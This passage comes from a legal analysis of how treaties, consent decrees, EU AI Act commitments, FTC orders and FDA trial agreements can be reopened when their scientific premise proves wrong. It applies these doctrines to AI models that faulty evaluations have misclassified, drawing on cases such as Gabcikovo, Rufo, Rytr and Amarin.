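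Article 62 is very hard to satisfy. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes it as available only in exceptional circumstances. Neither Article 62 nor the article on mistake applies to a promise by an AI developer, because the Convention covers only treaties between states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) covers international organisations but not companies. The two articles would matter, however, if governments concluded a treaty on AI, such as one restricting models above an agreed capability threshold, and then found that the test behind the threshold measured the wrong thing.

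### The Danube dams

The International Court of Justice applied these rules to a scientific dispute in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube for electricity, navigation and flood control. Hungary became worried about damage to drinking water and wildlife, and stopped work at its Nagymaros site in May 1989. It later abandoned the project, and in May 1992 gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. That October, Czechoslovakia diverted the river on its own territory to run the half of the project it had built.

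In AI terms, Hungary was claiming under-classification, because it thought the project was more dangerous than both states had believed in 1977. It first argued that it had acted out of necessity. The judges replied that uncertainty, however serious, could not by itself prove the "grave and imminent" peril that the law requires. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects, and that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were completed. Hungary also had other ways to protect itself, such as treating Budapest's drinking water, even if they cost more.

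Both sides submitted extensive scientific evidence, but the judges found they did not need to decide whose was better. They also noted that both states had carried out many studies before signing, so Hungary presumably knew the state of the science when it accepted its obligations. Hungary's objection that those studies had been inadequate did not help its case.

Hungary also argued that advances in environmental knowledge amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. The judges held that these advances were not completely unforeseen. The treaty's general duties to protect water quality, nature and fishing already allowed the parties to take account of new knowledge, which weakened Hungary's claim that it could leave.

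The same flexibility helped Hungary when the judges decided what the treaty now required. They described the treaty as "not static" and held that the parties had to assess the environmental risks by current standards, not those of 1977. They told the two states to reassess the effects of the power plant and negotiate how much water should flow into the old riverbed. They also declined to order Hungary to build the Nagymaros dam, which no longer had a purpose because both sides had given up the method of operation it was meant for. In the judges' view, good faith required the parties to put the purpose of the treaty ahead of its literal terms. Both states had broken the law, and each owed the other compensation.

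A lawyer could cite the judgment as an analogy in a dispute over a contract between a regulator and a company, but not as a precedent. Suppose a developer has promised to run a particular filter and, more generally, to keep its safeguards appropriate to current evidence. If new tests show that the filter protects nobody, the developer could argue that the general duty now requires something else, though it could hardly argue that it has no duties left. If it had promised only to run the filter, its argument would be much weaker.

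Under the reasoning in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, a developer's statement that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability in a model, like OpenAI's about Astra, would probably not establish a peril serious enough to excuse a state from its obligations under an AI treaty.

### Changing a consent decree

A consent decree is a settlement that a court issues as its own order. It is easier to reopen than a contract in one respect, because the court can change it even if the parties wrote no reopening clause. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932). In 1920, five leading meat-packers had agreed to a decree that broke up their alleged monopoly, without admitting that they had violated any law. The decree also barred them from trading in 114 other foods, mostly fish, vegetables, fruit and groceries. Ten years later, two of them, Swift and Armour, asked for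 permission to sell groceries because their industry had changed.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a decree regulating future conduct is provisional, so a court may adapt it as conditions change. But he wrote that only "a clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions" would justify a change, and the meat-packers lost. They were still huge and owned the refrigerated railway cars and branch houses needed to distribute food cheaply, so they could still undercut smaller grocers, as the government had feared. In 1929, Swift and Armour each sold over $1 billion worth of goods, while their thirteen chief competitors together sold $407 million.

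He also insisted that the question was not whether the decree had originally been right. In contract law, by contrast, a party does better if it can show that the premise was never true. Federal court rules let a party reopen a judgment because of a mistake or newly discovered evidence, but only within a year. A developer that learned after two years that its model had never been dangerous would have to argue that the new evidence was itself a change in circumstances, and a judge might well answer that only people's understanding of the model had changed.

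Sixty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court relaxed the test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Massachusetts had agreed to build a new jail with single cells for people awaiting trial. The number of detainees then grew faster than planned, and in 1985 the trial court approved a larger building but still required single cells. In 1989, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which filed a brief in the case, the sheriff asked to put two people in each of 200 cells. The trial judge refused, applying Cardozo's "grievous wrong" standard. The Supreme Court held that Cardozo had not meant those words to block nearly every request for changes, and adopted a more flexible two-step test.

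The party asking for the change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, for instance by making compliance substantially more onerous, and that its proposal is suitably tailored to the change. The officials could ask the court to solve the problem created by overcrowding, but they could not use overcrowding as an excuse to reduce the decree to the constitutional minimum. Likewise, suppose a decree required an AI developer to block both finding software flaws and writing attacks. If new evidence showed that only finding flaws was harmless, the court should relax only that part of the decree.

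The justices declined to require that a change be unforeseeable, since nobody can anticipate everything that might happen during the life of a decree. But a party that actually anticipated the change and agreed anyway has a heavy burden to convince the court that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and should still be released.

This test, too, can work against developers that publish careful predictions. Anthropic wrote in June that somebody would probably find a universal bypass of Fable 5's safeguards eventually. If it had promised in a consent decree to keep those safeguards effective, it could hardly have argued that such a bypass was unexpected. A developer that had published no prediction would be in a better position, unless the regulator could prove that the developer's staff had privately expected a bypass.

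It is unclear how far the relaxed test helps companies. The jail decree concerned the reform of a public institution, and Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found that lower courts disagreed about whether to apply the test in other kinds of cases. A regulator opposing a developer would probably argue for Cardozo's stricter standard because he developed it for a decree against companies.

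None of the AI commitments in the previous section is a consent decree, so neither case applies to them directly. A consent decree would most plausibly arise if a lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring undertakings ended in an agreed judgment. A Delaware or California court would probably hear that case, and it would apply its own state's rules. Federal Trade Commission consent orders differ from consent decrees because an agency issues them and a statute sets the grounds for reopening them.

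### When the state changes the rules and pays

The doctrines so far mainly concern whether a duty continues. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) instead concerned who should pay when the government lawfully changes its rules.

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the federal insurer of savings institutions could not afford to close all those that were failing, so regulators encouraged healthy institutions and outside investors to take them over. To attract buyers, regulators let them count "goodwill", roughly the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the value of the assets, towards the capital they were legally required to hold. In 1989, Congress largely ended this treatment, which suddenly left some buyers with too little capital.

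The government had to pay damages for breach of contract. As the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* explains, the main opinion reasoned that a promise to bear the cost of a change in the law does not take away Congress's power to make the change. Such a promise therefore does not break the rule from *Stone v. Mississippi* that a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect the public. The government also argued that it owed nothing for a "public and general" act, meaning a law that applies to everyone rather than one aimed at a particular contract, but this failed largely because the 1989 law had the effect of releasing the government from its own promises.

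Not all the buyers succeeded. They and others filed about 122 related cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hughes v. United States*. In *Hughes*, an appeals court held that the private party had accepted the risk of a change in regulation. So the result depends on how the contract allocates that risk.

No published AI instrument makes the government bear the risk of a mistaken classification. The 30 June letter leaves that risk with Anthropic, and Executive Order 14409 gives developers no enforceable rights. The unpublished August framework could contain a promise like the one in *Winstar*, though officials have said nothing to suggest that it does. For now, an American developer that loses a model to a mistaken classification has no contract to sue on. European developers could not rely on *Winstar*, because it concerns American government contracts.

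A future agreement could include such a promise. The authority might agree that one set of safeguards is enough for two years, keep its power to demand more if new tests reveal a greater danger, and pay the developer's costs if it uses that power early. The developer could then invest in the agreed safeguards with less fear of losing its money. But officials might hesitate to act on a real danger if they had to pay for it, and taxpayers would compensate a company because its model was more dangerous than it had claimed. The parties could reduce both problems by limiting payment to cases where the authority's own tests were at fault.

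## Reopening binding commitments in EU and US regulation

The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both turn a company's promises into a binding order, and both have rules for reopening such cases. The FTC may reopen a case whenever it believes the public interest requires it, and did so in December 2025 to cancel an order against Rytr, a small AI company. The Commission's power over AI models is newer, and the article that created it does not mention reopening, so a developer whose commitments rest on a faulty test would have to look elsewhere in EU law for a way to be released from them.

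### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

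The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, allows the developer to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no such risk. The developer must present these arguments with its notification. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, notes that developers allocate computing power well in advance. A developer may therefore have to make this case before it has a finished model to test.

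If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the category, and Article 52 gives the developer no right to try again. The article allows reassessment only of models that the Commission has individually designated, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Developers of these models must wait at least six months after the decision to request reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission has to take the request into account but need not reassess. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the developer must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

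In the invented case, the company might learn from tests on forty defended networks that its model cannot break into them. If the Commission designated the model, the company can submit the results after six months. If the model is in the category because of the presumption, the company can only write to the Commission and hope that it acts, though it could point out that the Commission must keep its public list of these models up to date. The company would have an easier time if it had miscounted its computation, because then the presumption would never have applied.

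Even for a designated model, it is debatable whether an old mistake counts as a new reason. If the test behind the designation had a scoring fault, the fault was there from the beginning and only its discovery is new. The developer probably has the better argument, since Article 52 requires the reasons to be new, but not the facts behind them. The European Commission could also release many models at once by raising the computation threshold, which it mentions as a possibility in its published answers about the Act. That would help a developer even if nobody had shown its model to be harmless.

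### From an evaluation to a binding commitment

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents leave this unclear, or to investigate systemic risks. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission can demand source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and any access that the developer's employees have. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering their ties to the developer over at least the previous twelve months.

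The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making either request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during this dialogue, the article's third paragraph lets the Commission make them binding by decision and declare that "there are no further grounds for action".

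The Commission must have a serious and substantiated concern to request mitigation measures, but the paragraph on commitments does not repeat this requirement. A developer can therefore bind itself on weaker evidence than the Commission would need to impose the same measure. EU competition law already allows this. In *Alrosa* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld a decision that bound De Beers to its promise to stop buying rough diamonds from its Russian rival Alrosa. The court reasoned that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could impose. A developer that later complains that the evidence was weak would probably face the same argument.

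A developer that settles early may also never learn that the evidence was faulty. Under the implementing regulation, companies can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings in a case that could end in a fine, and commitments can come long before then. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable, since a developer that watched the test could prepare its model for the next one. But if the testers' software counted abandoned attacks as successes, the developer might have no record that would reveal the error.

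The Commission does not appear to have published any decision under Article 93(3) by late 2026, which is unsurprising because its enforcement powers were only months old. Article 93 also does not require it to publish such decisions, so it could have made one without outsiders knowing.

### Fines for breaking a commitment

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four kinds of conduct that can bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover, but it does not list breaking a binding commitment separately. The closest item is failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93".

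The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is such a measure. The developer could reply that it offered the commitment without any request, that the implementing regulation mentions measures and commitments separately, and that the Act expressly makes broken commitments punishable when they concern AI systems, the products built on models. If the developer won, the Commission could still request the same safeguard as a formal measure and fine the developer for refusing. It could also fine the developer for an underlying breach of the Act, such as failing to reduce a systemic risk.

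This uncertainty matters most to a developer whose model was never dangerous. If breaking the commitment is not punishable by itself, the Commission would have to prove that the developer left a real systemic risk unaddressed, or request the filter again on evidence that would now have to be serious and substantiated. Both would be difficult if a sound test had shown that the model was harmless. But the decision would remain binding until the Commission withdrew it or a court annulled it, and few companies would want to risk losing 3% of their turnover in fines by breaking the commitment before then.

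Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments, including those in codes of practice, when it sets a fine. The article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. Presumably a developer that kept its commitments would pay less, so even a commitment based on a mistaken premise might be worth keeping for a while.

### The missing reopening clause

EU competition law has had a reopening clause for commitments since Regulation 1/2003. According to Mondaq's summary of Article 9(2), the Commission can reopen proceedings, on request or on its own initiative, if any of the facts on which it based its decision changes materially, if the companies break their commitments, or if they provided incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Companies can also ask the Commission to modify or lift commitments because the market has changed.

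EU legislators copied this clause into later laws on technology companies. Article 71 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has the same three grounds (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). The Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest platforms, has a similar provision (Better Regulation, *Article 25 Commitments*).

In July 2026 the legislators added the reopening clause to the AI Act too, but only for commitments about AI systems. The amending regulation, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), gave the AI Office new powers over certain systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over those built into very large platforms and search engines. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75b* sets out the three familiar grounds for reopening commitments about these systems. Article 93(3), which covers commitments about models,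 still has no such grounds. If an AI company made binding commitments about both its chatbot and the model behind it, only the chatbot commitment would have a reopening clause.

| Rule | What the Commission may reopen | Does a change of facts count? | Does incorrect information count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 9(2) | Competition cases closed with commitments | Yes, if material | Only if the parties provided it |
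| DSA, Article 71(2) | Cases against very large platforms and search engines | Yes, if material | If the company or certain other people provided it |
| AI Act, Article 75b | Cases about AI systems | Yes, if material | Only if the company under investigation provided it |
| AI Act, Article 93(3) | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 6(2) | Closed proceedings that could have led to a fine | A significant change in systemic risk counts | Yes, whoever provided it |

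The table's last row covers reopening a case that could end in a fine, which does not change the commitments. The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 6(2) of the regulation lets the Commission reopen such a case after closing it, on grounds that include, but are not limited to, broken commitments. Reopening the case does not help a developer that wants to stop running a useless filter.

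### An honest error by the Commission

Suppose the Commission's experts test the model from the invented case, and a scoring fault makes it look far more dangerous than it is. The company has supplied accurate information throughout. It offers to run its filter for three years, and the Commission makes the offer binding. A year later the experts find the fault.

The company has kept its promise, so it can't rely on breach as a ground for reopening. It could argue that the facts have materially changed, but it would meet the same objection as a developer trying to change an old consent decree, that only the authority's knowledge has changed. The company could reply that the decision was based on the test score, which has now changed from, say, twenty-six networks to four. A sympathetic official might accept this, since the clause is meant to keep commitments in line with reality. But the drafters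 listed incorrect information as a separate ground, which suggests they did not think a change of facts covered it.

The ground of incorrect information fits the error much better, but most of the clauses cover only information from the company. The DSA also covers information from others the Commission can ask for it, such as businesses that may know about the suspected breach. An outside laboratory's mistake might qualify under that wording, but a mistake by the Commission's own staff almost certainly would not. The narrower wording was a choice, since older EU competition rules, which applied until 2004, let the Commission revoke certain exemptions that rested on incorrect information, whoever had supplied it.

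Only the implementing regulation therefore covers the honest error, and it cannot release the company. This may not matter, because Article 93(3) lists no grounds for reopening, which plausibly leaves the Commission free to reconsider for any good reason, perhaps with more freedom than Article 75b would give it. But a lawyer could argue just as easily that legislators who wrote a reopening clause into Article 75b deliberately left it out of Article 93. The company has no text specifying when the Commission must consider its request.

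### Withdrawing a decision under general EU law

In *Algera* (1957), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution cannot normally withdraw a lawful decision that gave somebody rights, but can withdraw an unlawful one within a reasonable time. A serious factual error can make a decision unlawful, so the Commission could withdraw a commitments decision after discovering the scoring fault. The company would probably not object.

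The company would find it much harder to force a withdrawal. It has about two months to challenge a decision in the EU courts, which is little time to discover a fault in somebody else's software. After that, it can ask the Commission to reconsider on the basis of new and substantial facts. In *Inpesca* (2001), the judges treated a fact as new only if neither side knew or could have known of it when the institution made its decision. On a strict reading, this would exclude a fault that the Commission's experts could have found by checking their own work. Judges might hesitate to let the Commission benefit from its own carelessness, but the company could not rely on that.

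The problem is different if the Commission's test made the model look too safe. Suppose the Commission accepted a weak filter, declared that there were no further grounds for action, and then discovered that its testers had missed a dangerous ability. The developer might invoke *legitimate expectations*, the principle that people may sometimes rely on what an authority has led them to expect. In EU law, the principle applies only if the authority gave precise and unconditional assurances.

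The developer's best precedent is probably *De Compte* (1997). The European Parliament recognised that one of its officials suffered from an occupational disease, then withdrew the recognition within months because it had misunderstood the legal definition. The Court of Justice annulled the withdrawal because the official had not used false information to obtain the recognition and was entitled to trust that it was lawful.

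A developer that had been honest with the Commission could make the same argument, but the case concerned one man's benefits, and keeping the Parliament's mistake in place endangered nobody. The Commission also wouldn't have to act retroactively, because it could evaluate the model again and request stronger safeguards from then on, arguing that its declaration covered only the grounds it knew about. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it has preliminary evidence of a breach.

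EU law thus gives the Commission several ways to correct a classification that was too low, but a developer whose classification was too high mostly has to ask the Commission to correct it. A commitments decision could fix this by including a reopening clause, which Article 93(3) does not appear to forbid. The developer would need to propose the clause when offering the commitments, before the Commission makes them binding.

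### Commitments under the Digital Services Act

Two DSA cases suggest what an Article 93(3) decision might look like. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that rewarded users with points for watching videos and liking posts. The Commission worried that the rewards were addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had launched them without properly assessing the risk. TikTok offered to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding in August, 105 days after opening the case.

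Nobody had established how addictive the programme was. If a large study later found that it had no effect on how much time children spent on the app, TikTok could request reopening, but it would have the same trouble as the company in the invented case, because the programme would be no less addictive than it was in 2024 and TikTok would have supplied no false information. The study also would not refute the complaint that TikTok had skipped the risk assessment. A developer that releases a model without adequate testing could be in a similar position, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

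Commitments need not resolve a whole case, as the one against the shopping platform AliExpress shows. The Commission opened proceedings in March 2024, and in June 2025 it made commitments by AliExpress binding, including some on the platform's systems for verification, monitoring and detection (European Commission notice titled *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025)). Agence Europe's *European Commission validates certain commitments made by AliExpress* reports that some of the commitments address hidden links. On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings that AliExpress was still breaking the law in other ways.

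The Commission could divide an AI case in the same way, accepting a commitment to filter against cyberattacks while it kept investigating biological risks. This would make a wrong classification easier to correct, because a mistake about one danger would not affect the rest of the case. But if the commitment concerned a detection system, as AliExpress's did, the parties would also need to agree on how to tell whether the system works.

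Companies have strong reasons to settle these cases whatever they think of the evidence. *Cooperation, Commitments and the Digital Services Act* (National Law Review, 2025) compares two DSA investigations and attributes their very different outcomes less to the alleged breaches than to how each platform responded. An AI developer might therefore offer commitments about a danger it didn't believe in. If the danger turned out not to exist, the developer could not easily claim that it had been mistaken, since it had agreed for other reasons.

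### How the FTC reopens a consent order

When the FTC suspects a company of unfair or deceptive conduct, the company often settles by accepting a consent order. The order usually lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost the company more than $50,000. Under section 5(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. §45(b)), the agency may change or cancel an order if changed conditions of fact or law, or the public interest, require it.

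Either the company or the FTC can start the process. Under 16 CFR 2.51, a company files a request with sworn evidence showing in detail what has changed and why the order should change. The FTC invites public comments for 30 days and must decide within 120 days of the request. If the FTC acts on its own initiative, it follows Rule 3.72(b) and sends the company an order to show cause, which sets out the proposed changes and the reasons for them. The company has 30 days to answer. If the answer raises no factual dispute, the FTC can decide based on the written submissions.

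Under these grounds, a company has a stronger claim to reopening after a new development than after discovering an old mistake. The statute obliges the FTC to reopen an order if the company satisfactorily shows that changed facts or law require altering it. A developer that discovers its model was never dangerous can't easily show that any fact has changed, for the same reason as in the EU. It can argue instead that reopening is in the public interest, a ground broad enough to cover an error by anyone, including the FTC, but the FTC has discretion to refuse.

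The FTC can also reopen an order to make it stricter. In 2023 it proposed tightening a 2020 privacy order against Meta, alleging that the company had not fully complied. Among other changes, it wanted to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta contested the proposal. If an AI developer settled with the FTC on the basis of a low risk classification that proved wrong, the FTC could try to tighten that order too.

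### The order against Rytr

Rytr sells a generative AI writing assistant, which had a feature that wrote customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against the company. The FTC alleged that the feature wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers with fake reviews.

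Rytr had posted no reviews itself, but the complaint alleged that it had given others the means to deceive consumers. The complaint also alleged that offering the feature was unfair because it could produce many reviews without regard for their accuracy and had little or no legitimate use. The claim about legitimate use was in effect the order's technical premise. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

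Rytr settled without admitting liability, and the FTC finalised the order on 16 December 2024. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* describes the order as banning any AI service capable of generating reviews. The FTC's later account describes a narrower ban on services dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or advertised, promoted or offered for that purpose. On this account, Rytr could apparently still sell a general writing assistant that a customer might use to write a review.

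President Trump took office in January 2025, signed an executive order on removing barriers to American AI, and made Ferguson the FTC's chairman. He then dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that the FTC also had to review investigations begun under the previous administration.

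The FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025, barely a year after finalising it, and announced that the vote was 2–0. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025) notes that Ferguson and Mark Meador were then the only active commissioners, out of the usual five. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and gave up its right to an order to show cause and a 30-day period to answer.

### The FTC's reasons

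In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC relied on the public interest rather than changed facts. It argued that the 2024 complaint had never described a violation of the law and that the order therefore protected nobody.

The FTC identified three situations in which it or the courts had held a supplier responsible for giving others the means to deceive: the supplier provided deceptive marketing material, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew or had reason to know that its customers would use the product to break the law. It found that Rytr fitted none of these. The company had written no deceptive marketing, and the complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, producing a first draft that a customer could edit. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any customer using the reviews to deceive people, or even that anybody had published one.

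The FTC concluded that the unfairness theory failed because the complaint did not show that consumers had suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury. The complaint also gave no evidence for its claim that the feature had almost no legitimate use. Ferguson had objected more broadly in his dissent that the theory would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers or smartphones, since somebody might use any of them to create a false advertisement.

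The FTC then weighed the need to change the order against the need to keep it. It saw no reason to keep the order because it had decided that Rytr had broken no law. Its reason for changing the order was the burden on innovation in a young industry. It gave no figure for how much the ban had cost Rytr or how many other companies the ban had discouraged.

### Objections to the reversal

One can accept much of this legal reasoning and still doubt the result. The 2024 complaint concerned a feature built specifically to write reviews, not a general-purpose tool. Subscribers could use it to polish honest opinions, but someone who generates tens of thousands of reviews has almost certainly not bought and tried that many products. The 2025 order acknowledges only that some users generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, which makes the inference that those reviews were fake look weaker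 than it was.

The FTC also judged the case by what the complaint had alleged. Because Rytr settled, the agency never had to prove its claims at trial, and its lawyers may have left out evidence they would otherwise have used, so the lack of an allegation that anyone published a fake review doesn't show that nobody did. The FTC could have asked Rytr's heaviest users what they had done with the reviews, but its order describes no new investigation.

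The procedure did not make up for this. Once Rytr and the FTC agreed, no party had a reason to defend the order. Consumers who might have benefited from the ban were not represented, and the Commission had no members besides the two who decided the case, so no one could write a dissent.

The FTC would reply that it should not keep a company under an order for 20 years merely because nobody has disproved an allegation. This is a good answer if the complaint was legally inadequate. Ferguson and Holyoak made that argument in their dissents, before Trump was elected, so it is hard to dismiss the legal reasoning as an excuse invented to satisfy the White House.

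### Whether anyone disproved the premise

The FTC vacated the Rytr order on legal grounds, but the timing was largely political. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the agency cited both the Action Plan and the defective complaint. The Action Plan prompted the review, and changes in the commission's membership gave Ferguson's view a majority. It is impossible to know whether he and Meador would have reopened the case without the Action Plan.

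The 2024 majority had inferred from the feature's design and the volume of reviews that its likely only use was deception. The 2025 majority found this inference unsupported, but it did not test the feature, sample the reviews or establish what share of them were false. It therefore found the premise unproven, in the sense used earlier for evaluations, but did not refute it.

This makes *Rytr* an awkward precedent for a developer with a misclassified model. It shows that the FTC can cancel an order because the original case was wrong, even if the facts haven't changed, and can do so little more than a year after finalising it. But Rytr did not win by bringing better evidence, so a developer's chances might depend more on whether the FTC is sympathetic than on the quality of any new evaluation. A future FTC majority could probably use the same discretion to bring a new complaint against Rytr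 if the company offered the feature again, this time with evidence of what its customers did with the reviews.

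## Reopening clauses in medicine, pollution and wildlife law

The FTC used its broad discretion to cancel Rytr's order, and nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen if the case behind the order proved weak. In some other areas of American law, the rules settle in advance who bears the risk that the science behind a deal was wrong. A drug company bears most of it, even after the regulator has agreed to its trial design. A polluter that settles with the government usually stays liable for contamination nobody knew about. A landowner with an approved wildlife protection plan can leave most of the risk to the government.

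### Agreements about drug trials

A large drug trial takes years, so a company wants to know beforehand whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will accept its design. Through a *special protocol assessment*, the company can get the agency's written agreement on the main points, such as which patients to enrol and what result to measure. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) warns that even a successful trial under such an agreement does not guarantee approval, because the agency still reviews the whole application.

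Once testing has begun, section 355(b)(5)(C) of title 21 of the U.S. Code allows a change only if the company agrees in writing or the director of the FDA division decides that someone has since identified a "substantial scientific issue" essential to determining whether the drug is safe or effective.

This wording depends on when someone identified the problem, so it can cover a premise that was false from the beginning. The EU and FTC grounds that require a change of facts are poorly suited to that case. The FDA's guidance expressly lists a better understanding of existing knowledge, data suggesting that the agreed measure is a poor indicator of patients' health, and false or incomplete information from the company.

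The FDA must give reasons for rescinding an agreement. It first notifies the company in writing and offers a meeting, and it may consult outside experts. If it still rescinds the agreement, it sends a letter setting out the supporting data, and the company can appeal within the agency. According to the guidance, the FDA rescinded less than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements from 1997 to 2016. Rosebraugh (2015), in *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*, a sworn statement by an FDA office director, reports ten rescissions out of about 1,000 agreements, but over only seven years. Rescission is rare by either count, though the two don't quite match.

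### How Amarin lost its agreement

The drug company Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil. In July 2009 it agreed with the FDA on the design of a trial, called ANCHOR, to test whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients who still had high levels while taking statins to control their cholesterol. Lowering triglycerides in these patients was meant to prevent heart attacks and strokes, which ANCHOR did not measure. The agreement was therefore based on the assumption that a drug that lowered triglycerides would also prevent some heart attacks and strokes.

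The FDA partly hedged against this premise being wrong. It required Amarin to enrol at least half the patients for REDUCE-IT, a much larger trial that would count heart attacks, strokes and similar events directly, before it would consider the company's application. The U.S. District Court (2015) that heard a later lawsuit recorded Amarin's claim that meeting this requirement cost more than $100 million and took over 16 months.

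ANCHOR met every goal in the agreement. Over 12 weeks, Vascepa lowered triglycerides by 21.5% relative to placebo. But between 2010 and 2013, three trials of other triglyceride-lowering drugs in patients taking statins reported no significant reduction in cardiovascular events. The largest, HPS2-THRIVE, had 25,673 patients. On 16 October 2013, an FDA advisory panel voted 9–2 against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT finished. The FDA rescinded the ANCHOR agreement thirteen days later. Amarin's appeals within the agency failed, and in April 2015 the FDA refused to approve the new use without evidence that Vascepa prevented cardiovascular events.

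Amarin objected that the other trials had tested fenofibrate and niacin, which work differently from Vascepa. This is a fair point, so the trials made the premise less certain for Vascepa but did not refute it. But the statute requires only a substantial scientific issue. The FDA would have had a weaker case under contract law, because it knew when it signed that triglycerides were a proxy and had arguably accepted the risk.

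The FDA also applied the new evidence to Amarin's competitors. According to Rosebraugh, it removed use with statins from the labels of Trilipix (a form of fenofibrate) and Niaspan (niacin). This makes it hard to argue that the agency was looking for an excuse to refuse Amarin.

The FDA's timing is easier to criticise. The first of the three trials reported in March 2010, and that May the agency amended the ANCHOR agreement without ending it. Rosebraugh explains that the agency waited for the two later trials before removing the competitors' uses. That was reasonable, since one disappointing trial might have been a fluke. But Amarin was paying for ANCHOR and REDUCE-IT in the meantime.

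Amarin's main loss was permission to market Vascepa for patients like those in ANCHOR. Doctors could still prescribe it to them, because the FDA had already approved the drug for patients with very high triglycerides and doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. The court noted Amarin's statement that over half of Vascepa prescriptions in the year to March 2014 were for such patients. Amarin sued in 2015 for the right to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results, but did not ask the court to restore the agreement.

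### REDUCE-IT and its placebo

The REDUCE-IT trial, whose results came out in 2018, followed 8,179 patients for a median of 4.9 years. *Identification and management of patients at high-risk for cardiovascular disease* reports that 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had a cardiovascular event, compared with 22.0% on the placebo. At that rate, treating about 21 patients for five years would prevent one from having an event. The FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in December 2019, six years after it rescinded the ANCHOR agreement.

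On these figures, Vascepa worked, but that doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to rescind the ANCHOR agreement. The agreement rested on the assumption that lowering triglycerides was enough to show a benefit, and REDUCE-IT did not test whether Vascepa protected patients by lowering their triglycerides. In STRENGTH, a later trial of another omega-3 drug, triglycerides fell but patients had no fewer cardiovascular events, so the FDA may well have been right to distrust triglycerides as a proxy.

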